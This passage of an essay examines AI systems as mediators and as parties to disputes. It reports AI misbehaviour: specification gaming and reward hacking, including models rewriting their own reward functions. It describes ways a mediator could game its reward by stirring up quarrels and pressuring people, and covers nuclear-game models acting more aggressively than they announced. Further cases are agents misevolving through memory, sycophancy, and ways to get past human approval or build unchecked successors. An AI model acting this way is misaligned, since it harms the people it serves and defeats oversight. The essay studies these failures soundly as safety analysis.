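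The same reasoning applies to small disputes. Fearon notes the close parallel with research on why people go to trial when settling would save both sides legal fees. A mediator only has to bring two neighbours' estimates of how a lawsuit would end close enough together for a settlement, even if they still disagree. If A in the example lowered its estimate from 80% to 65%, it would accept anything above 55, making a deal between 55 and 60 possible.

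According to Fearon, rational states with the same information should make the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. Sharing that information is difficult because a weak state would also claim to be strong, and a strong one may prefer to keep its strengths secret. Before the war of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, and a historian Fearon quotes suggests that Japan's deliberate secrecy may have contributed. A mediator might hear each side in confidence and reveal only whether a deal is possible. That would protect military secrets, but one side could still exaggerate to the mediator in the hope of a better deal.

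Fearon's result requires that the parties don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, can divide what is at stake finely enough, and can trust each other to keep the agreement. War doesn't have to follow when one of these conditions fails. Erik Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's explanations give necessary but not sufficient conditions for war, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what a mediator should work on than for predicting which disputes will turn violent.

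### Humanity and AI as the two parties

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate our decisions and are roughly as powerful as we are. He leaves out vastly more powerful systems because they would have no need to bargain with us.

Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Test scores are a poor guide to how well an AI would fight, and there has never been a war of this kind. AI systems may also draw different conclusions from the same data. He thinks many humans will assume that AI systems can only be docile, and will in effect put their chance of victory at 100%. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, these people would demand at least 90, and the AI would accept only if it put its own chance of victory at 20% or less.

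His second worry is that AI systems will keep getting stronger. Suppose there is a prize of 100 this year and another next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both. Humanity has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next year, and each side would still lose 10 by fighting. War now is worth 160 − 10 = 150 to humanity. If humanity waits, the AI can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war next year, so it will leave humanity at most 30 of that year's prize. Even if the AI gave up all of this year's prize, humanity would get at most 130 from peace, so it would do better to attack now.

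Both sides in this example understand the situation correctly, and both would do better under a deal that gives humanity between 150 and 170 of the total of 200 than by going to war now. But the AI would have to let humanity keep at least 50 of next year's prize, when the AI will be strong enough to insist on more for itself. A mediator who finds such a deal can't settle the dispute unless somebody can also enforce it. Goldstein adds that some concessions would themselves shift the balance of power. For example, an AI that agreed to have an off-switch would become weaker, which could make humanity's later promises less reliable.

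Goldstein's third worry is that a war might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies often observe obvious mutual limits, such as sparing each other's civilians, but AI systems may have no civilians or cities to spare. He suggests deliberately creating similarities between humans and AI systems, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. For the other problems, he recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth.

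*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) uses a simpler model of the problem, without bargaining, in which humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because, whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't solve it, since the victim of a breach wouldn't be around to sue.

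Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. Humans would still exploit them, but less harshly. In one version, an obedient AI gets a payoff of 1,500, which beats the 1,000 it would get by fighting back, and humans get 3,500, which beats the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This peace depends heavily on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI might also expect humans to withdraw the right later, because honouring it reduces their payoff.

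Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A human might trade computing power for an AI's medical discovery. Ordinary courts could enforce a deal of this size, and both sides would be better off. Either side would lose all future trade by attacking, so if that trade is valuable enough, peace is the better choice for both. This requires humans to have something worth selling. Salib and Goldstein expect that to remain true for longer than many people think, because even an AI that is better at everything may prefer to spend its time on what it does best and buy the rest. If they are right, somebody will have to settle many small contract disputes between humans and AI systems, and a limited mediator might be very useful for that.

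Both models treat humanity and AI as two single parties. A reader objected to this in the comments on a forum post of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and *From Conflict to Coexistence* makes a similar point about Goldstein's model with Salib. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, to become powerful enough to compete with states. That answers the objection for AI, but humans who disagree among themselves may be unable to offer the AI a single deal, or to keep one. Another reader objected that a dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival, and so impossible to negotiate with. The bargaining model does assume a party that can weigh an offer, so it would not cover an AI that pursues its goal without considering offers, however skilled the mediator.

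### Disputes that don't fit

All these methods need something that the parties can divide or trade. Fearon thinks few issues are indivisible by nature, because people can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But he also cites the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Two candidates could in principle have alternated as king, but doubtless nobody suggested this, because the Spanish would never have accepted it. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. On that view, a lottery for the throne would fail because the loser would not honour the result, and a mediator should look for guarantees rather than a cleverer division.

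Disputes over identity are harder. Suppose Ann and Ben have a daughter, and Ann wants to raise her as a Catholic while Ben wants to raise her as a Muslim. They could alternate weekends, but each may feel that a half-time religious upbringing doesn't count as one. If the mediator asks how many points the child's faith is worth compared with the car, they may be too offended to continue. The calculation needs that number, but refusing to give one may be part of what their faith means to them.

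Bargaining is also a poor way to find out what is true. If Ann says she paid Ben for his half of the car last year and Ben denies it, they might settle according to how likely each is to win in court. That ends the quarrel without establishing whether she paid, and sometimes that is enough. But if the Dexters and the Sinisters compromised by driving down the middle of the road, they would have more accidents than if either side had won. Factual disputes call for something more like the LessWrong commenter's preliminary program, since Adjusted Winner wouldn't help find a misconception. A limited system that handled both kinds of dispute would need both skills and a way to tell which one to use.

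Finally, none of these methods can determine who counts as a party. Nash's formula has one bracket for Ann and one for Ben. If their daughter practises the piano every day, adding a third bracket for her might well change the recommended division. Ben may object that she is a child and that the piano is his. The formula can't settle that argument, because the mediator can apply it only once the number of brackets is fixed.

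## What AI systems have achieved as mediators and as parties

Software already settles a great many disputes in which people have fixed the parties, relevant facts and possible outcomes in advance. Results for messier disputes are mixed and come from two easily confused kinds of study. The AI either helps other people agree or is itself a party and negotiates for something at another party's expense.

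A program that helps Ann and Ben divide their belongings loses nothing by suggesting that Ann give up the car, but it would lose something by making a similar concession if it were a party to the dispute. A friendly general AI would probably have to behave well in both roles, because it would mediate between its users and also deal with people and AI systems whose goals conflict with its own.

### Marketplaces and an online tribunal

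The largest caseloads are in online shopping. In slides held by the US National Archives, Colin Rule, who set up eBay's dispute service, said it handled more than 60 million disputes a year. He said software alone resolved 90% of them and described most outcomes as amicable. These figures are old and come from an insider, so they are better evidence of the service's scale than of its fairness.

Some of these disputes depend on a single recorded fact. ChannelX reported in *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015) that eBay had confirmed that algorithms decide cases that meet specific criteria. ChannelX saw little problem with this when the question is whether a payment arrived or a parcel has a tracking number, but wanted human judgement for less clear-cut cases. Software that decides such a simple case is an arbitrator, so it doesn't have to find out why the buyer is angry or what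 else the buyer might accept. If the marketplace also controls the payment, it can carry out the decision at once, without relying on the loser to keep a promise.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal gives software a smaller role, using it to advise people but not to mediate or decide. The tribunal opened in 2016 and deals with small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, condominium disputes, some road accident claims and a few other matters. A free program called the Solution Explorer asks people simple questions, explains the law that applies to them and offers templates for writing to the other side. Anyone who then files a claim can negotiate with the other side online. If they can't agree, a human case manager tries to help, and if that fails too, a tribunal member makes a binding decision.

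According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and 25% of these uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people resolved their disputes by themselves. Some probably did, but others may have given up. The program is anonymous, so it is hard to find out which.

The tribunal closed 6,928 disputes that year, and 54% of them ended by consent or because the applicant withdrew. That figure combines settlements with claims that people simply dropped. Monthly statistics from the Civil Resolution Tribunal list the two separately. In one month of 2026, it closed 548 small claims:

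- 232 because the applicant withdrew
- 190 because one side failed to respond or to follow the rules
- 104 by a final decision
- 22 by a recorded agreement

Many people withdraw a claim after reaching an agreement, so the true share of settlements could be anything from 4% to 46%.

The average dispute took 277 days in 2024/2025, up from 208 the year before. The tribunal blames rising demand and a shortage of staff and tribunal members. A program that only gives advice cannot replace those people. A tribunal member can turn an agreement into an order that the courts will enforce if somebody breaks it. The outcome figures don't show how many people keep their agreements without such an order.

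### Arbitration that a person signs

*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (American Arbitration Association, 2025) announces a system for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases*.

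The law firm Quinn Emanuel described the procedure in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Both sides submit their documents, the system summarises the case, and the parties comment on the summary. The system then drafts an outcome using a standard rulebook and the reasoning of past decisions. A human arbitrator checks its reasoning and certifies the final result.

The association claims that this saves 35–45% of the cost and at least 20–25% of the time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives the association's estimate that cases lasting 60–75 days could take 30–45. But Quinn Emanuel noted that the system had not issued a single award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, so these savings were still forecasts. The association accepts that nobody would trust an arbitrator that gave an answer two seconds after somebody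 pressed a button.

The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses one party's documents to make a non-binding prediction of the outcome. On Fearon's account of bargaining, such a forecast could help when both sides expect to win. But if each side gives the simulator only its own version of events, both might become more confident.

Other providers have been more cautious. Bloomberg Government reports that JAMS, a competitor, offers AI transcription and has otherwise only issued guidelines for cases that involve AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a court is being asked to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts an award with AI has delegated his job to it.

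### Language models as mediators

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is about political opinions. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of a system they called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups wrote down their views on a political question. The system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would endorse, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The 5,734 participants, all in the UK, generally preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and the views of people in the same group often moved closer together.

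This system drafts a statement, and the group decides whether to endorse it. But the participants did not have to give anything up. Two neighbours could both endorse a statement that good fences are important and still disagree about who should pay for theirs.

Later studies looked at disputes where the parties have something to lose. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) summarises several that used recorded or curated conversations. In one, outside raters preferred a language model's messages to those of novice human mediators. In another, human mediators got better results when they acted more like a model later recommended. In a third, models were better than people at choosing suitable interventions and writing compelling messages. These studies don't show how angry people would respond to a model mediating their dispute live.

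Hale and Gratch therefore ran a live experiment. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with the AI model GPT-4o playing the buyer. The buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one, while the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle whether the buyer would get a refund, whether each review would stay up and who would apologise. Some disputes were mediated by GPT-5, some by an untrained person, and some had no mediator.

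| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 47.3% |
| Nobody | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI has the best figure, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If the mediator made no difference, samples of this size would still vary this much about half the time.

There is better evidence that the AI improved the quality of the deals. Like Ann and Ben, each seller had spread 100 points over the issues beforehand. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed. The buyer's instructions gave 57 points to a refund and only 14 to keeping the review up. If the buyer gets half the money back and takes the review down, the buyer gains about 28 points and gives up 14, compared with getting no refund and leaving the bad review up. The seller gains 30 and gives up about 19, so both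 are better off.

The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it might offer the parties two complete packages to choose from, while a human mediator might only say that both sides would have to compromise. When the two sides cared about different things, pairs with the AI tended to earn more combined points than pairs with a human mediator, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

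The sellers also became calmer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI spoke to 0.18 just after. Anger might have faded anyway, since mediators tend to step in when it peaks. To test this, Hale and Gratch had a model mark the points in unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, or after human mediators spoke.

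However, another language model, GPT-4.1, rated the emotions. Its ratings of anger correlated moderately with those of human raters (0.58), but its ratings of sadness and fear hardly did (0.10 and 0.03), and the measure of negative emotion includes all three.

The experiment was also easier than real mediation because both kinds of mediator could see how each side had spread its points. They did not have to get honest numbers from people with a reason to lie, which is the difficulty that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem addresses. Even honest numbers may not stay accurate. When the participants stated their preferences again after the dispute, the two rankings matched only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). This fits Cox's view that talking changes what people take their interests to be, although careless answers could also explain the mismatch.

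GPT-5 proposed solutions but could not impose one, so it was a true mediator. The experiment can't show whether the agreements would last, because the jersey was imaginary and the participants had no promises to keep afterwards. Hale and Gratch add that the experiment used novice mediators and an AI buyer, so the results may not apply to trained professionals or to disputes between two humans.

Other researchers have simulated the disputants as well, which makes it easier to test many cases. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) covers hostile online arguments and calls the models' abilities "promising yet uneven". Closed models such as GPT and Claude did better than open ones, both at judging an argument and at steering the people in it towards calmer conversation. *ProMediConv* (2026) uses 972 Chinese legal mediation cases to measure how far a mediator shifts the disputants' state, and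 it found persistent limitations in current models.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) counts a mediation as successful only if every party accepts. It measures satisfaction and the risk of a lawsuit separately, because people may accept a deal and still resent it. These distinctions are useful for the LessWrong proposal, which rewards any declared agreement. But the parties are simulated, so a tenant who accepts a repayment plan never has to make the payments.

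### AI leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have often chosen extreme conflicts for studies in which AI systems play the parties. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified military conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

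Payne then had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, some against each other and some against copies of themselves. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

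| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice this way, though it had chosen very aggressive actions both times.

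The models' failure to make concessions is more relevant to dispute settlement. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game, even when losing badly. The models sometimes became less violent, but the mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices.

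GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of the games without one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted restraint based on GPT-5.2's behavior up to then. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

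At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the conflict reached nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An observer who saw only the early turns would have judged it much too favourably.

These results don't show that the models would start a real war. The models were playing characters, and the game always declared a winner, even when neither side had defeated the other. In Fearon's account, states settle to avoid the losses from fighting, which matter much less to a player who only wants to win. Each model also had only 14 records, counting both sides of its game against itself. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes arms control scenarios as well as escalation, and may be a better test of whether models can cooperate when cooperation is the task.

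An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can punish or reward each other's past behaviour. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when hostile opponents took advantage of them. GPT-5.2's nuclear attacks would be hard to predict from that record. How a model treats an opponent seems to depend heavily on the situation as well as on the model.

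### Sharing a lake

Conflicts over a shared resource are closer to everyday disputes. Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to test whether groups of language models can share a resource without using it up. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each simulation as having five agents that run on the same model. The agents take what they want from the resource each month, and whatever is left grows back at a set rate.

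Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. The five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 15 in one month, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50. After that, they can each take only 5 tonnes a month without shrinking the stock. Each agent may still have an incentive to take more and rely on the others to hold back.

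According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, and most failures happened because the models could not think through the long-term consequences of taking too much. If that is the main problem, more capable models should do better. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models did survive more often in GovSim.

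But intelligence alone may not be enough for cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so. A model that predicts a shared resource will run out may still take its share first because it also predicts that the others will use it up.

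GovSim also gives every agent the same rights, which makes it a poor model of disputes between parties with different rights, such as a landlord and a tenant. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a version in which one agent is allowed to take everything that is left.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the five agents make their own laws. They discuss rules for the fishery, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for taking too much, move fish from one agent to another or expel an agent. In the harshest version, the catch can't keep all five alive. The agents readily wrote laws that would save the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them.

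It isn't clear that this should count against them. People in a lifeboat might also refuse to vote somebody overboard, and few would call them unfriendly for it. The dispute is also far from simple, because no fallback is acceptable to all five. The experiment does show that finding a solution and getting the parties to accept it are separate problems.

### The Concordia contest

A system that cooperates in a familiar game may fail in a new one. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a contest held in 2024 to test this. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which then faced situations and partners their designers had not seen. The situations included merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, friends choosing a pub and two villages negotiating an alliance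 against raiders.

The organisers tested each agent in two ways. In some tests, copies of the agent made up most of the group, which showed whether they kept cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' behaviour. An agent that applies a fixed standard of fairness might do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second.

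The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The ability to persuade also best distinguished the top agents from the baseline.

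Every team had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could only write the code around it. This made the contest fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform. Several teams also reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice situations than in the new ones, and this finding may be more likely to apply to those models. A dispute-settling system developed only on cases about fences and deposits could have the same weakness.

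### From one role to the other

An AI system's record as a mediator shows whether it can work out what people want and find a deal they will accept, but not whether it would accept a similar deal that required it to give something up, because a mediator never has to. GPT-5 kept suggesting trades in the jersey dispute, while GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, never made a concession in a nuclear crisis. The difference in role may not explain this contrast, because the models, the stakes and the instructions also differed. GPT-5 was told to be neutral, and GPT-5.2 was told to act as the leader of a superpower.

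None of these studies compares the same model in both roles. Hale and Gratch used different AI models for the mediator and the buyer, and did not study how the buyer behaved. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* simulates the parties as well as the mediator, but it scores only the outcome of the mediation and the quality of the proposed solution.

Comparing the two roles directly would not be difficult. Researchers could have a model mediate the jersey dispute several hundred times and note which trades it recommends. They could then have the same model play the buyer and see whether it accepts those trades when the seller offers them. Giving the model a real stake would be harder. A model told to want a refund may only be acting the part of an annoyed customer, and the same doubt applies to the nuclear games and the fishing.

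Some abilities carry over between the roles. A mediator has to understand what each side wants and expects, and so does a negotiator who wants to exploit the other side. Payne's models were often good at predicting their opponents, and they used these predictions to decide when to bluff. Better mediation scores might therefore come with a greater ability to deceive, which was Cox's worry about an unfriendly AI that negotiates well.

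The language models in these experiments are also limited only by how people use them. Hale and Gratch turned GPT-5 into a mediator with a short set of instructions, and with different instructions it could write software or play a head of state. eBay's rules for missing parcels are a much better example of a limited system, but applying them doesn't require understanding anybody. With language models, developers have reversed the commenter's order by building the more general system first and then restricting what it does.

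Finally, even a mediator can have a stake in the outcome. The human mediators in the jersey experiment earned a bonus only if the two sides reached a deal, and the commenter's system would have the same incentive. The incentive is the same whoever gets the refund, but it favors a deal even when one side would be better off walking away.

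## How the system's goal and limits can fail

The LessWrong commenter wanted a system that makes peace, but the design rewards something slightly different. Its total score is

*R* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

with one term for each dispute that both parties declare settled. Here *w* is a novelty weight, which is 1 for the first dispute of its kind and lower for later ones. A system that tries to make *R* as large as possible has several options besides honest mediation:

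- It can provoke disputes. It might ask two neighbours who have never discussed their hedge whether they think it is too high.
- It can split one dispute into many. A quarrel about a fence becomes separate quarrels about its height, its colour and its cost, and if these count as three new kinds, the score is 3 instead of 1.
- It can press the weaker party. If Ann can't afford a lawyer, talking her into a bad deal may be quicker than finding a good one.
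- It can count silence as consent, for example by announcing that anyone who hasn't objected by Friday has agreed. The commenter wants both people to say they agree, but somebody has to define what counts as saying so.
- It can change what people want. Ben will stop arguing about the piano if the system convinces him that he was never any good at it.

None of these involves suggesting violence, which is all that the commenter prohibits.

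Suppose 100 disputes arise in a town and a system earns one point for each dispute it settles. An honest system settles 70 and earns 70 points. Another system settles the same 70, but also stirs up 50 more disputes and settles 40 of them, earning 110 points.

| | Honest system | System that stirs up disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 150 |
| Settled | 70 | 110 |
| Share settled | 70% | 73% |
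| Left open | 30 | 40 |

The second system scores 57% higher, although the town has ten more open disputes and 40 other pairs of people have had a pointless quarrel. Its success rate is also higher, because the quarrels it started are easier to end.

The builders could subtract points for each open dispute. Causing disputes earns the second system 40 extra points and leaves ten extra disputes open, so the penalty would have to be more than 4 points per dispute to deter this. If the system got good enough to settle all 50 disputes it caused, no penalty of this kind would deter it. A heavy penalty would also give it a reason to talk people out of complaining at all.

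Researchers call this sort of behaviour *specification gaming*, which means exploiting flaws in a task's specification. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates gaming that happens while a model is in use from *reward hacking*, in which a model learns during training to exploit a badly chosen reward. The commenter's system could do either.

It is less clear how likely the system is to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on reward hacking as consistent but weak. In one of the two studies it assesses, researchers trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. The main uncertainty, according to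 the review, is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

### Repairing the reward

One fix is to count only disputes that people bring to the system. It could then no longer write to neighbours about their hedge, but it could still influence how many people come back. If it settles the hedge dispute by having the neighbours share the cost "fairly", they will probably return next spring to argue about what "fairly" means. The fix also rules out what the commenter hoped for, a system that finds disagreements and resolves them before they become dangerous.

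The builders could also have somebody independent ask both parties whether they really accept the deal. This would stop the system from counting silence as consent, and it would make pressure easier to detect. But people may gladly accept a deal that somebody else pays for. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer service agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings customers gave it. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, which pleased customers at the shop's expense.

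People may also approve of advice that makes their own conflicts worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Some used a version that tended to endorse whatever they had done, and others used one that did not. Those who used the endorsing version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

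The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum in which members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A mediator would find it harder to flatter Ann in front of Ben, but many mediators also talk to each side alone.

Later checks would catch some of these failures. If the system earned its reward only after six months of peace, vague or pressured settlements would often fail before the system received it. A check after a week might miss them. *Orienting AI Toward Peace* (Stray, 2023) recommends optimising AI systems for long-term outcomes and cites research in which users took three to six months to react to changes in a system's recommendations. But a check after six months can't easily distinguish a person who is satisfied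 from one who has given up. It also can't undo a change in what people want. If the system has convinced Ben that he is no good at the piano, he may still believe it in six months, and he will say that he is happy with the deal.

A cap on the reward limits how much the system can gain by any of these methods. With a cap of 70 in the example, the honest system reaches the maximum and has no reason to start quarrels, but it also has no reason to help with the other 30 disputes. With a cap of 100, the honest system falls 30 short, so it could again gain more reward by starting quarrels. To choose the right cap, the builders would need to know in advance how many disputes an honest system can settle.

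Another problem with caps is that they remove the reward for doing more, but not the reward for being more certain. In *The Friendly AI Game*, one player proposed an AI that only had to deposit $100 in a bank account and would then shut down. Another replied that even if the AI could do this with 99.9% probability by ordinary means, it might start a nuclear war to distract anyone who could interfere, because this would add another 0.099 percentage points. A mediator that can only send messages is in no position to start a war, but it could keep writing to Ann and Ben to make sure that they still agree.

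Together, these repairs would make honest mediation a much better strategy than it is under the original reward. They would probably be enough for a weak system with only a few ways to affect people. But a system that gets better at persuasion will also get better at producing sincere, lasting consent to bad deals, and none of the four repairs detects that.

### Limits on what the system can do

Builders might therefore rely less on the reward and more on limits, starting with where the system operates. *The Friendly AI Game* began with such a proposal. Somebody at a meet-up in London suggested building an AI that cares only about a small geographical area. Another person pointed out that it would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

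The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale. Suppose a mediator earns its reward only for settling disputes on Elm Street, where the residents are quarrelling over parking spaces. It could earn the reward by persuading half of them to park on Oak Street, which would shift the problem to the people who live there.

The mistake is to limit what the system cares about without limiting what it affects. Another player proposed confining an AI's influence to one region and defining that region in several ways at once. With only one definition, an AI confined to France might annex the rest of the world to France, and one confined by coordinates might hack satellites to make them report false coordinates. A critic replied that even moving a single air molecule eventually has effects everywhere, so somebody must specify which outside effects matter. The mediator would have to know, for example,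 that people on Oak Street care about the parked cars but not about the sound of Elm Street's residents walking home.

A limit on subject matter is easier to state, but the novelty weight works against it. If the weight halves with each repeat, a system that handles only fences soon gets almost no reward for another fence dispute, so it has a strong incentive to find something new in each one. The limit also rules out some good settlements. One neighbour might accept a higher fence if the other stopped practising the drums at night, but a system that can discuss only fences can't suggest this.

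Limits on actions have to cover more than violence. The builders could also ban threats and lies, and have a person approve every message. Players of *The Friendly AI Game* discussed a similar plan, in which an AI submits its plans to a simulation of its designer. One objected that the AI might stumble on words that manipulate the designer into approving anything. Another imagined ten thousand tiny changes to the world, each harmless alone, that add up to a catastrophe. Similarly, a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of the 40 messages that a mediator sends Ann, although together they wear her down until she gives in.

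The player who imagined the tiny changes added that the AI would have to summarise its plan for the designer, and that an AI able to tell which details are morally important would not need the oversight. Somebody answered with the example of a waitress who mentions that the ice cream contains peanuts because she doesn't know whether this matters to the customer. This is a good answer for simple disputes, where a mediator could flag that one side has received ten times as many messages as the other without understanding why a reviewer might object. The answer works less well when nobody can list in advance what is worth flagging.

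Finally, the builders could prevent the system from modifying itself. Banning it from rewriting its own code isn't enough, because an AI with safeguards might build another AI without them, as one player pointed out. Preventing the system from writing or running any programs would rule that out, but it can still change through its memory, as the customer service agent did while its underlying model stayed the same.

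Shao and colleagues tested this more systematically with seven language models and 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave each model a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated what had earned good feedback before, even though it harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary experience would mislead a model. Telling the models to treat the records only as a reference reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%, compared with zero when they had no records.

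Erasing a mediator's memory after each dispute might therefore prevent this problem, although the mediator then could not learn from its mistakes. This limitation is acceptable for a precursor system, because its developers can study the results and release a corrected version, but not for the commenter's main design, which is supposed to improve itself.

### Too narrow to understand a quarrel

Limits on a system's knowledge and abilities would be more reliable than limits on their use, since a program with no knowledge of people can't manipulate them. But it might not be able to mediate between them either. When Ben says, "Fine, take the piano", a mediator has to work out whether he is agreeing or about to walk out. To do that, it may need to know who taught him to play, what happened last weekend and how people talk when they are hurt. A system with all this knowledge is no longer very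 narrow, and it could also use the knowledge to pressure Ben.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a narrow skill can require broad training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to compute whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of ones and zeros is odd or even. Four easy tasks each used a different set of four positions, and a hard task used all 16. When they trained 40 networks only on the hard task, none learned it within two billion examples. When they included the easy tasks, 27 out of 40 did. The networks probably learned to solve the four small problems first and then only had to combine the answers.

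Understanding a dispute may likewise depend on simpler skills, such as following a story or noticing sarcasm. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that broad training is sometimes necessary, but it doesn't establish whether mediation requires it.

Another approach is to train a broad system and then remove what it doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried to delete neurons so that a network would keep one skill and lose another, but the two skills often shared neurons, and the unwanted one could partly survive. Extra training that pushed unnecessary connections towards zero separated them much better. However, the two skills in this experiment were unrelated. It would probably be harder to remove a language model's ability to exploit Ben's grief while keeping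 its ability to recognise that grief, because both rely on much of the same knowledge.

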